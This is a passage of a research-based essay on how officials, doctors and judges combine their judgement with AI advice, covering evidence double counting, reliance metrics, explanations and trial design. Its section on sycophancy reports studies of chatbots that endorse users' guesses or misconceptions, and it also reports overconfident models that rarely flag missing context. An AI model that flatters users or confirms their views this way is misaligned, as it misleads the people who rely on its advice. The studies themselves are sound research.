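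Suppose a caseworker starts with even odds that a child is at risk. The family's file favours "at risk" by 4 to 1, meaning that such a file is four times as likely if the child is at risk as if the child is not. The caseworker then visits the home, and what they see there counts 6 to 1 against. If the file and the visit are independent pieces of evidence, the caseworker can multiply the odds:

$$\frac{1}{1} \times \frac{4}{1} \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{2}{3}, \quad \text{a probability of } 40\%$$

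An AI that has read only the file now reports 4 to 1 in favour of "at risk". The caseworker has already counted that evidence, so the probability should stay at 40 per cent. A caseworker who treats the report as new evidence counts the file twice:

$$\frac{1}{1} \times \frac{4}{1} \times \frac{4}{1} \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{8}{3}, \quad \text{a probability of about } 73\%$$

The decision may well change, even though the AI has read the file correctly and the caseworker has done the arithmetic correctly. The visit was the best evidence in the case, and it now counts for too little. If the AI's 4 to 1 had come from school records that the caseworker couldn't see and that were independent of the other evidence, 73 per cent would have been the right answer. The caseworker therefore has to know what evidence the AI's answer is based on, and can't tell this from the score alone.

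Overlap also depends on what the official has taken in from the file. If the caseworker had skimmed 300 pages and missed the two that mattered, the AI's reading would add something.

### Low, middle and high overlap

Amin and colleagues use a model to find out when double counting does more harm than the advice does good. They imagine a large pool of equally informative clues about a case, some held by the official and some by the AI. The information overlap, $\lambda$, is the share of the AI's clues that the official already has. The strength of each side's evidence is its precision (the inverse of its variance), written $\tau_H$ for the official and $\tau_A$ for the AI, and $\tau_0$ is the precision of what anybody would assume before seeing the case. In the model, the official knows how strong each source is but wrongly believes that the two are independent.

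| Overlap | Weak AI | Stronger AI | Very strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: $\lambda < \tfrac{1}{2}$ | Official with AI is best | Official with AI is best | AI alone is best |
| Middle: $\tfrac{1}{2} < \lambda < \bar\lambda$ | Official alone is best | Official with AI is best | AI alone is best |
| High: $\lambda > \bar\lambda$ | Official alone is best | AI alone is best once it is more precise than the official | AI alone is best |

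The boundary between middle and high overlap is:

$$\bar\lambda = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\tau_H}{2(\tau_0 + \tau_H)}$$

When overlap is low, most of what the AI contributes is new, and this outweighs the double counting no matter how weak the AI is. When overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes the official's decisions worse, and the AI helps only if its precision exceeds $(\tau_0 + \tau_H)(2\lambda - 1)$. When overlap is high, the official with AI is never the best of the three.

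The middle range can be narrow. If $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ are both 1, high overlap begins at three quarters. At an overlap of two thirds, the official with AI does best only when the AI's precision is between about 0.67 and 1.11 times the official's. An agency could easily buy a tool too imprecise to help its officials, then replace it with one precise enough to decide better without them.

These thresholds come from a model with one bias and bell-shaped errors, not from measurements. Officials who distrust the software would give its advice too little weight, which would reduce double counting but also make less use of any new information it contained. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to later research. They suggest training AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know.

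### Whether AI alone eventually wins

In the model, the overlap stays about the same as AI improves, because a better system draws more clues from the same pool and the official already knows roughly the same share of them. The official keeps double counting those clues, which does more harm as the advice gets stronger, so the AI alone eventually outperforms the two together.

The conclusion would not hold if people learned to use the advice perfectly, because an official who could always copy the AI would then never do worse than it. Partial learning would delay the point at which the AI alone does better. But learning depends on feedback, and many officials get little. A hotline caseworker who closes a report may never hear what happened to the child, and an academic who recommends rejecting a paper seldom finds out whether that was a mistake. Amin and colleagues leave learning over time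 to future work.

The conclusion also depends on how much evidence the AI can reach. Suppose that the starting assumption has a precision of 1, and that all the records an AI could ever read add another 1. A caseworker knows a quarter of what is in the records and has also made observations in the home that are worth 1, so $\tau_H$ is 1.25 and $\lambda$ is 0.25. Once the AI has used all the records, the model gives an expected squared error of 0.50 for the AI alone, 0.44 for the caseworker alone and 0.36 for the two together, even though the caseworker still double counts. The AI would need a precision of about 3.2 to do better alone than with the caseworker, and the records can supply only 1. So even in the model, and without any learning, automation is not inevitable if officials hold enough good information that the AI can't get.

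Experiments offer some support for this. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to value properties with an AI's help and found that they could achieve synergy by using contextual information that the AI lacked. In a second study, differences in ability between the people and the AI also helped. But extra information does not always help. The counsellors in Sarbin's study interviewed every student and still did no better than the clerk's equation.

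An agency can also unintentionally change the overlap between what its caseworkers know and what the AI knows. If caseworkers must type up every home visit and the software reads their notes, the AI gains access to information that only they had. If they make shorter visits because the AI's score seems reliable, they have less to add. Both changes bring the agency closer to the point where the AI does better alone than with a caseworker.

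### Why no fixed rule is safe

Officials might avoid double counting if the agency combined the two judgements by rule, for example by averaging the probabilities or following whichever side was more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, examined all rules of this kind for yes-or-no decisions. They assumed that both sides are calibrated, meaning that 80 per cent of the cases to which a side gives an 80 per cent probability turn out to be positive. They called a rule reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate side in any setting. This is a weak requirement, but they proved that any rule that meets it must follow the same side in almost every case.

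A hypothetical set of 200 reports shows how a sensible rule can fail. The caseworker and the AI each give 100 of the reports an 80 per cent probability of risk and the other 100 a 40 per cent probability.

| Caseworker | AI | Reports | Children actually at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80 | 80 |
| 80% | 40% | 20 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 20 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 80 | 40 |

The caseworker and the AI are both calibrated. If each investigates whenever the probability is above 50 per cent, each is right on 140 reports, or 70 per cent. They disagree on 40 reports. On those, averaging their probabilities gives 60 per cent and following the more confident side gives 80 per cent, so both rules lead to an investigation. None of those 40 children is at risk, so either rule is right on only 120 reports, or 60 per cent, which is worse than the caseworker or the AI alone.

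If the agency had recorded both judgements and the outcome for each report, it would have noticed that disagreements were false alarms. It could then have closed those reports and been right on 160, or 80 per cent, which is synergy. Calibration shows how often each side is right overall, but not how often it is right when the other side disagrees.

The theorem shows that every rule that really combines the two does worse than either alone in some setting, but such settings may be rare. Peng and colleagues identify two kinds of extra knowledge that make combination safer. One is knowing that the two sides' errors are independent, which an agency can't normally assume when both have read the same file. The other is joint data of the kind that helped in the hypothetical hotline example.

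In a method called learning to defer, developers collect past cases with the AI's prediction, the person's judgement and the outcome, and use this joint data to train the system to identify cases that it should pass to a person. This is a more principled way to sort cases than sending people the ones that are difficult for the AI. However, Campagner and colleagues point out that either the AI or the person decides each case alone, so the method never combines information from both, and that it does not suit existing systems that always give an answer. They also cite a proof that finding the best arrangement of this kind is computationally infeasible in general. The person's judgement may also change, because an officer who sees only difficult files all day might judge them differently from one who sees a mixture.

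Joint data also go out of date when a supplier changes the model. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines how a person can safely use an AI without knowing how accurate it is. A cautious rule guarantees an improvement if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's. If the two tend to err in the same direction, guaranteeing an improvement requires the AI to be more accurate or the person to be less accurate.

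Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5, a language model from 2025. The human and GPT-5 errors had a correlation of 0.96 on a benchmark of real-world events and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Some of the correlation on real-world events is probably unavoidable, since everybody is wrong in the same direction about an event that nobody could foresee. Telling a language model to think differently from other forecasters made the correlation negative in only one of 12 tests, so it is not a dependable way to get an independent second opinion.

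### When overrides help

Campagner and colleagues derived conditions for synergy that an institution can check by counting. Suppose the final decision always follows either the official's answer or the AI's. The pair then achieves synergy if and only if the official is right in more than half of the cases where the decision follows the official against the AI, and the AI is right in more than half of the cases where it follows the AI against the official. If the AI is more accurate than the official, the institution needs to check only the cases where the official overrode the AI, because meeting the first condition then guarantees the second.

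In all seven clinical studies analysed, doctors made their own diagnosis before receiving a second opinion, and there was synergy in three of the studies. The published counts also show how doctors responded to disagreement.

| Study | Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept the right answer | Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor accepted the correction | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 91% | 16% | No |
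| Heart traces | 86% | 41% | No |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 85% | 37% | No |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 85% | 34% | No |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 78% | 34% | Yes |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 64% | 77% | Yes |
| Spinal X-rays | 90% | 81% | Yes |

In the four studies without synergy, the AI alone was more accurate than the doctors alone. Campagner and colleagues attribute the lack of synergy to the dominance trap, but the counts suggest underreliance, the opposite of the excessive deference that the trap implies. Doctors in those studies rarely gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong. They failed mostly by rejecting right advice, and in the knee study they were right in only 202 of the 440 cases in which they rejected the AI's advice.

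This may be partly because people make a diagnosis before they see the advice, and then have a reason to defend their diagnosis. The studies can't confirm that, because participants never saw the advice first and most of the studies used a simulated AI. But an institution that uses AI as a second opinion to prevent blind deference should also expect its staff to ignore some good advice.

### Choosing for a particular decision

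The theory suggests first listing the evidence the AI uses and the evidence the official uses. At a child-protection hotline, the software might read years of county records while the caseworker listens to the caller. If caseworkers then spend most of their time rereading the records, overlap is high and they may count the same evidence twice, once through the software's score and once through their own reading. The county could leave the records to the software and have caseworkers concentrate on the call, which would reduce overlap and save time. But a caseworker who never opens the records cannot notice that the software has matched the child to the wrong family, so some overlap is needed to catch such errors. As a compromise, caseworkers could read the full records for a random sample of reports.

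An agency without joint data can fall back on the exception in the theorem by Peng and colleagues, in which one side decides and the other intervenes only when it is certain. In Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. An officer who has a decisive fact like that, which the software lacks, should override the software. A strong feeling about the case is not enough, because the exception covers only people who are always right when they are certain, not those who are right 95 per cent of the time. Where the law requires an official to decide, the same division can still apply, with the official responsible for finding decisive facts that the software could not have had.

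This theory is harder to apply to manuscript review, because there is no agreed later outcome for calculating the value of the advice. An editor can still separate out tasks with checkable answers, such as whether the totals in a table add up or whether a cited paper exists. When reviewers judge merit, the editor can ask them to write down their own view before they see the AI's, which at least records how often the AI changes their minds.

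## Presenting advice so that people use it well

Asking reviewers to write down their own view before they see the AI's is one choice about how to present advice. Once an agency has decided who does what, it must also choose whether to show a confidence figure, whether to explain a recommendation, and how readily an assistant should agree with the official using it. Ugale (2026) argues in *Bias in the Loop* that agencies should treat these choices as design problems. Under pressure, fraud examiners predictably lean on a risk score or look for familiar patterns, so checking the model's accuracy is not enough.

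### How misuse shows in the data

Officials can follow advice that is wrong (overreliance) or reject advice that is right (underreliance). They can also follow advice mainly when it fits a stereotype or their existing beliefs, which researchers call selective adherence.

To detect overreliance and underreliance, an evaluator needs the official's first answer, the AI's answer, the final decision and the truth. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measures reliance with two rates, both taken from cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first:

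$$R_{\text{self}} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept}}{\text{cases where only the person was right}} \qquad R_{\text{AI}} = \frac{\text{right AI answers adopted}}{\text{cases where only the AI was right}}$$

When a person and an AI disagree, $R_{\text{self}}$ is the share of their own right answers that the person keeps, and $R_{\text{AI}}$ is the share of the AI's right answers that they adopt. A low $R_{\text{self}}$ means overreliance on the AI, and a low $R_{\text{AI}}$ means underreliance. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, add the two rates together. Someone who sticks to their own answer in 70 per cent of disagreements, regardless of who is right, will keep 70 per cent of their right answers and adopt 30 per cent of the AI's, so the rates sum to 1. Only a person who can tell good advice from bad will score above 1. In the seven clinical studies that Campagner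 and colleagues analysed, the sum ranges from 1.07 for knee scans to 1.71 for spinal X-rays.

Asking officials how much they trust the tool is a poor substitute for these counts. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites one experiment in which reliance rose while trust stayed the same. In another experiment it cites, radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but they relied on it just as much.

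Selective adherence may not show up in either rate. To find it, an evaluator has to compare how often officials follow the same advice about different groups of people, for example by changing only the name on a test file.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments in which participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so there was no evidence of automation bias. The second, with 904 participants, confirmed this but found selective adherence. People were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when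 the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result might not hold in another country or ten years later. Their test for automation bias is also narrow, because someone who wrongly deferred equally to the algorithm and the expert would not be counted as biased.

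Prior views can matter as much as stereotypes. In *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Officers who respond this way will catch some of a system's mistakes, but they will rarely use its advice to correct their own.

### Recording a judgement before showing the advice

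If officials answer first, the agency can calculate both rates, but their first answer doesn't shield them from the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far pathology experts moved from their first assessment towards the AI's:

$$w = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{AI} - \text{first}}$$

A value of 0 means that the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means that the expert adopted its answer. The average was 0.51. Moving halfway would be the best policy if the two assessments were equally accurate and their errors independent. More worryingly, the experts moved further toward the AI's answer under time pressure, even though time pressure doesn't make the advice better.

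Answering before seeing the advice can also encourage people to stick to their first judgement. Earlier experiments cited in *Annie, Are You Okay?* found that people often discount advice that is far from that judgement, and that those who overestimate their own performance rely too little on an accurate AI. In another experiment, though, clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they had strongly disagreed with it.

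In a study by Riedl and Weidmann, some participants answered questions alone and then reconsidered them with a language model. Their first answers disagreed with the AI's in 1,395 cases, and $R_{\text{self}}$ and $R_{\text{AI}}$ summed to 1.47, so they were fairly good at telling which answer was right. (The sum is approximate because the researchers inferred the AI's answer from its usual performance on each question.) Answering first therefore seems compatible with good use of advice, and it is worth the extra time where an agency mainly fears overreliance, but it may make matters worse where staff already ignore a good tool.

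### Confidence figures

A confidence figure should help officials decide which recommendations to examine closely. It can do this only if it is calibrated, and language models' stated confidence often isn't. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which models' stated confidence was near the maximum, averaging 94 per cent, whether their explanations were good or bad.

Words such as "possibly" avoid false precision, but *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out that people differ substantially in how much doubt they read into them. A number that the agency has checked against its own past cases is better. Even a good number may not be enough, because officials still have to act on it. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people who saw both the AI's advice and its confidence still did worse than unaided people when the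 AI was wrong. Nobody saw the advice without the confidence figure, so the experiment can't show whether the figure reduced the damage.

### Explanations

Explanations often make advice more persuasive without helping people spot bad advice. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked 124 people to judge whether news articles leaned left, right or neither, and to rate their confidence. They then saw a label and an explanation from GPT-4, a language model, and could change their answer. Their confidence rose whether or not GPT-4's label matched the publisher's usual classification. The odds of switching were about three times as high with detailed explanations as with brief ones. A publisher's usual classification is a rough guide to a single article, so some switches away from it may have been improvements. But if the explanations were helping people tell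 good labels from bad, people should not have become equally confident when the label matched the classification and when it didn't.

In other experiments, explanations made little difference. They had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust, and no effect on accuracy in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues gave conflicting results on whether explanations help. The type of explanation probably matters. An official can check "the claimant's March payslip is missing (page 14)" in seconds, but cannot quickly check a fluent paragraph about the overall pattern of a claim. None of these experiments directly compared these two types, so an agency should test its own explanations on cases where the AI is wrong.

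### Prompts that force reflection

To interrupt the habit of accepting AI suggestions, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people engage with a problem before they can go on. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did, but participants tended to dislike the ones that worked best.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a language model's work. Its 214 participants did writing tasks such as analysing a long set of product reviews, for which the model produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered short questions about what the plan assumed, another answered questions about what would happen if one of its steps changed, a third answered both sets and a fourth answered none.

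Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both sets of questions brought no further benefit and may have been worse. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, though, which is another reason not to choose a design by user ratings. A benefits office could ask officers "What does this draft assume about the claimant's household?" before they open a draft decision. Each participant used the system only briefly, so it is unknown whether officers would still think about the question after seeing it 500 times.

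Financial incentives also make people take more care, but the effect is modest. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films and deliberately supplied AI advice that was nearly always wrong. In one experiment, when no money was at stake, people with access to the advice got 10 per cent of answers right, compared with 28 per cent for people without access. When people with access gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, they asked for advice a little less often and got 17 per cent right.

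### Counter-arguments and the agreeable assistant

An assistant can also offer questions, counter-arguments or further evidence instead of a recommendation. What it offers depends partly on its sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whatever the user seems to think.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to guess the rule behind the sequence. The rule was "all three numbers are even", though many people think of "goes up by two". After each guess, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence meant to fit the true rule. The chatbot chose this sequence differently for each group.

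| How the chatbot behaved | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers, whatever the person had guessed | 29.5% |
| Chose examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the person's thinking, with no instruction about examples | 11.8% |
| Chose examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Had no special instructions | 5.9% |

The uninstructed chatbot did about as badly as one told to confirm every guess, and it made people more confident. More people dropped out of the random group than the others, but even if every dropout had failed, about a quarter of the random group would still have found the rule.

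Batista and Griffiths explain the result with a short piece of probability theory. Suppose that someone has seen evidence $d_0$ and states a guess drawn from their current beliefs, and that the assistant then supplies evidence $d_1$ chosen to fit the guess. If the person treats $d_1$ as an unbiased sample, their belief in any hypothesis $h$ is, on average, the same as before:

$$E\big[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\big] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

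Each person, however, becomes more certain of their own guess. Suppose 60 of 100 reviewers lean towards rejecting a manuscript and 40 towards accepting it, and each asks an assistant that finds only points supporting their view. There will still be about 60 rejections and 40 acceptances, but all 100 reviewers will feel surer. This can happen even if none of them is biased or careless.

Counter-examples to the current guess helped, but less than random examples did. This may be because a counter-example rules out only that guess, while random examples show how much variety the rule allows. This suggests that it may be better for the reviewer to ask the assistant for the manuscript's main strengths and weaknesses before giving any opinion than to ask it to attack the reviewer's opinion.

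The largest experiment on sycophancy had a more encouraging result. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investments, forecasts and gifts to strangers. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided without AI, after chatting with an ordinary language model, or after chatting with one told to be more sycophantic. The ordinary model gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, chatting with it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations and, on tasks with a right answer, raised accuracy by 0.12. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic model narrowed the gap less but didn't widen it.

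Different comparisons help reconcile the two experiments. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic assistant with no assistant, while Batista and Griffiths compared one with an unbiased assistant and had no group working without AI. Sycophantic advice can be better than none and still much worse than unbiased advice. The models in the decision experiment could also contribute facts that people lacked, and the gap narrowed more where they stated more facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments. In the number game, the chatbot could contribute only examples, so examples chosen to suit the user provided almost no information. The number of questions the model asked users was unrelated to how much the gap narrowed, which is mild evidence against relying on questions alone.

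*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested a more extreme contrast. Twenty-four students each repaired two faulty machine learning programs, one with a chatbot designed to endorse their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that corrected them. The students performed significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot and more often followed irrelevant or wrong advice. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71 per cent noticed no difference. An agency therefore can't rely on staff complaints to reveal an overly agreeable assistant. It can instead give the assistant the same file twice, reversing the official's stated leaning the second time, and compare the answers.

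### Certainty, gaps and failed steps

The wording of an answer influences people even when its substance stays the same. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier work showing that a confident tone increases trust in wrong answers as well as right ones. Hedges are an unreliable guide to which answers need checking. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models' hedged answers were wrong 64 per cent of the time and their unhedged answers 40 per cent, but 75 per cent of the wrong answers contained no hedge. An official who checked only the hedged answers would therefore miss most of the errors.

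*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that well-placed hedges can make people less likely to accept an AI's errors. When researchers hedged all of an AI's wrong statements and none of its right ones, acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59 to 34 per cent, with no significant effect on acceptance of the right ones. Hedges based on the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty worked less well. About three in ten of them fell on right statements, and acceptance of those statements dropped from 87 to 49 per cent. Acceptance of the errors that the AI failed to hedge rose slightly, from 56 to 62 per cent. The differences with self-placed hedges were not statistically significant, but they point to a danger that once some answers carry warnings, people may take the absence of a warning as reassurance.

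An assistant can also say what else it needs to know, but language models seldom do this unprompted. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that left out essential context. When models answered them, only 27 of 471 answers (5.7 per cent) stated an assumption or noted that something was missing. Just over half of the answers to such questions were wrong. In a benefits office, a model could confidently calculate a claimant's entitlement without saying that it had assumed the claimant lives alone.

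People are also less likely to admit ignorance when an AI has supplied an answer. Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about films and could always reply "I don't know". In the first two experiments, people without AI gave that reply 36 and 44 per cent of the time, compared with 6 and 3 per cent for people who could consult it. In a later experiment, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale while accuracy fell by about two thirds. The effect was just as strong when people saw the advice without asking for it. The researchers deliberately made the advice wrong, so these figures don't measure how often AI misleads people in practice. But officials may leave a "cannot decide on this evidence" button unused if a fluent answer appears next to it. The assistant itself should withhold a recommendation when the file lacks a required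 fact.

The same reasoning applies to steps that failed. If an assistant cannot open two of the nine attachments in a case file, its summary still looks as complete as any other. None of these experiments tested the effect of disclosing such failures. The software can list unopened documents and failed searches automatically, which would be more dependable than relying on the language model to mention them.

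### Dialogue compared with one-way advice

Most of the problems described so far involve a person who receives an answer and then accepts or rejects it. In a dialogue, the person can also ask for reasons, supply missing facts and challenge mistakes. Riedl and Weidmann examined whether dialogue improves on choosing between two answers, using data Chang and colleagues (2025) had collected from 667 people on 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants first answered questions alone, typically three, and then answered nine with a randomly assigned model, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. They earned ten cents for each correct answer.

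Riedl and Weidmann found that people working alone answered 55.5 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-4o and 39 per cent for Llama. After adjusting for question difficulty and participants' ability, they found that GPT-4o improved people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. People with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone, which is evidence of synergy. The 32-point gap between the two models shrank to about six points when people worked with them.

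People improved even on questions that the AI could not reliably solve, meaning those it got right in no more than half of its attempts when tested alone. Working with the AI multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2 on these questions, compared with 4.1 on questions it could reliably solve. Some of the improvement may have come from the AI producing the right answer during the conversation and the person recognising it. A stricter comparison covers only questions that the person and the AI would each probably get wrong. On these, pairs did 4.6 points better than they would have by always following whichever of the two was more accurate on the question.

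To separate skill at the questions from skill at working with AI, Riedl and Weidmann gave each person $i$ a solo ability $\theta_i$ and a collaborative ability $\kappa_i$. Each question $j$ has a difficulty $\beta_j$, which changes by $\gamma_j$ when people have AI help:

$$\text{alone: } \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_i - \beta_j \qquad\qquad \text{with AI: } \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \kappa_i - (\beta_j + \gamma_j)$$

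Working with AI seems to take more than the skill of working alone. Solo ability ($\theta$) and collaborative ability ($\kappa$) had a correlation of 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, whose solo ability was easier to measure. Even on the most cautious reading, 38 per cent of the variation in collaborative ability was unrelated to solo ability. Weaker solo performers gained most from the AI, partly because stronger ones had less room to improve. An agency that gives a new assistant to the caseworkers who do best alone may therefore not be choosing the people who will use it best.

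People with high collaborative ability tended to write messages that took account of what information the AI had and what it still needed. Riedl and Weidmann call this theory of mind, the capacity to reason about what another agent knows. It predicted how well people performed with AI, but not how well they performed alone. Riedl and Weidmann used a language model to score the messages, and they acknowledge that the finding is a correlation. Messages also earned credit for providing context and asking for clarification, so the scale may partly measure good prompting rather than theory of mind. Either way, an agency could try teaching those habits.

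Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which 1,621 people judged book or beer reviews, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, and the others saw a fixed AI answer with its confidence and an explanation, but could not reply to the AI.

| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
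| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| People with AI advice | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Change from people alone when the AI was right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
| Change from people alone when the AI was wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |

All three tasks showed synergy on average, but people with advice did worse than people alone on each of the 23 items that the AI got wrong. The gains came almost entirely from deferring to the AI when it was right, so they would shrink if the AI became less accurate and people deferred just as often. On book reviews, the figures imply that the advice would start to do harm if the AI's accuracy fell below about 63 per cent. Riedl and Weidmann found that, for the logic questions, the advantage over whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, might not hold for a different set of questions.

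The contrast favours dialogue but isn't a clean test, because the two experiments used different people, questions and AI systems. The one-way advice was also definitely wrong on the 23 items, while a language model that usually fails a question may still have helped in a particular conversation. A proper test would give two groups the same model and cases and let only one group reply to the model. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites evidence that dialogue improves reliance compared with static explanations but can produce overreliance when the AI is wrong.

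### How far multiple-choice questions resemble official cases

Some official tasks resemble these questions. A clerk checking whether a creditor's papers prove the debtor's last address has a fixed set of answers, and the evidence is in the file. A hotline caseworker also chooses from a short list, but the report may omit the most important fact, and the choice may have no knowable right answer.

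The biggest difference may be whether people can check an argument. Someone who gets a muddled physics explanation from a weak AI can find the mistake and reach the right answer, which could explain the gains on questions that the AI could not solve. A caseworker can't work out from an argument alone whether a child will come to harm. The participants also answered only about a dozen questions and gave no written reasons, and their answers affected nobody else. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that their questions represent a small part of real collaborative work.

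Their moral reasoning questions are probably the closest to official judgement, and AI advice helped least with them. With GPT-4o, people changed a wrong answer to a right one on 26 per cent of those questions, compared with 32 per cent in physics. But even these questions had an answer key. Judging the merit of a manuscript is more like judging the slant of a news article. Explanations from GPT-4 changed people's minds about slant and made them more confident, but there was no agreed answer, so it is unclear whether their judgement improved.

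## Testing the arrangement in a live setting

An agency needs to run a trial on its own cases to learn whether an assistant will improve its officials' decisions, because experiments with exam questions and film clips cannot show this. A supplier's accuracy figures can't show it either, since they measure only how well the tool predicts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, treats how well a tool predicts as separate from two other questions: whether it predicts better than judges, and what happens when judges receive its advice.

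### Steps in a trial

A trial of advice on a yes-or-no decision, such as bail or hotline screening, can follow six steps:

1. Choose the outcome and the comparator before seeing any results. Decide how to weigh each kind of error and which groups of people to compare.
2. Record how officials decide without the AI, including how much they differ from one another.
3. Run the AI silently, so that the software stores an answer for every live case but shows it to nobody.
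4. Let chance determine which cases show the advice, and keep storing the AI's answer for the others.
5. Follow what happens to the people affected, for as long as the outcome takes to appear.
6. Compare the two arms of the trial (the cases with advice and the cases without), overall and for each group.

Running the AI silently, with its output hidden from officials, shows whether the software can handle live records and provides a baseline for how often officials agree with it anyway. An official who agrees with the AI in 75 per cent of cases might have agreed in 70 per cent without seeing its output, so a high rate of agreement does not by itself show heavy reliance.

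A trial can randomly assign cases, officials or whole offices to receive AI advice. Assigning cases works even with very few officials, but an official who sees advice on half of the cases may learn from it and decide the other half differently. Assigning officials reduces that problem but requires many more officials, because a trial with four would mostly measure how those four differ.

Officials in both arms also need to know what counts as a good decision. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues that outcomes measure the quality of decisions only under strong assumptions, such as that people have the right incentives and enough information to learn the probabilities. If the evaluators count a missed child as ten times as bad as a needless investigation, and the caseworkers think the two are equally bad, the caseworkers will score poorly because they are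 pursuing a different aim. The agency should give everyone the aim and the weights in writing. If only the officials with the AI receive them, the trial will partly measure the effect of the instructions.

Practice with feedback may matter too. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) raises the possibility that the lack of synergy in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis could be partly due to how researchers usually study collaboration. Seeing the right answer after each case can help people judge both their own decisions and the AI's advice. In live work the answer may arrive a year later or never, so an agency could let officials practise on closed cases with known outcomes before the trial starts.

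### Selective labels

Outcomes are difficult to follow because the decision determines which ones can be observed. A judge at a bail hearing wants to know whether an arrestee would commit a crime if released, but the court can find out only if the judge releases the person. This is called the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that it extends well beyond criminal justice, especially to decisions that screen people in or out. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives loans and school and job admissions as examples. A university, for instance, doesn't see how the applicants it rejected would have done there.

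Leaving detained people out of the analysis can make a harmful tool look good. Suppose 20 per cent of the people released by judges without an AI go on to offend, compared with 15 per cent of those released by judges with one. The judges with the AI may have chosen better whom to release, or they may just have detained more people.

Statistical adjustment for age, charges and criminal record may not be enough. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a judge may see information that the records lack. Two arrestees with identical records can therefore differ in the way that led the judge to release one and detain the other.

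### How the unknown part cancels out

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, showed that a randomised trial can measure the change in judges' errors anyway. Consider all the cases in one arm, and let

- $F$ be the share in which the judge releases someone who then offends,
- $G$ be the share in which the judge releases someone who does not offend, and
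- $U$ be the share in which the judge detains someone who would not have offended.

The judge is wrong in the cases that make up $F$ and $U$, so the misclassification rate is $M = F + U$. The court can count $F$ and $G$, but not $U$.

Everyone who would stay out of trouble if released is in either $G$ or $U$. Because chance assigned the cases, the share of such people is the same in both arms, apart from sampling error:

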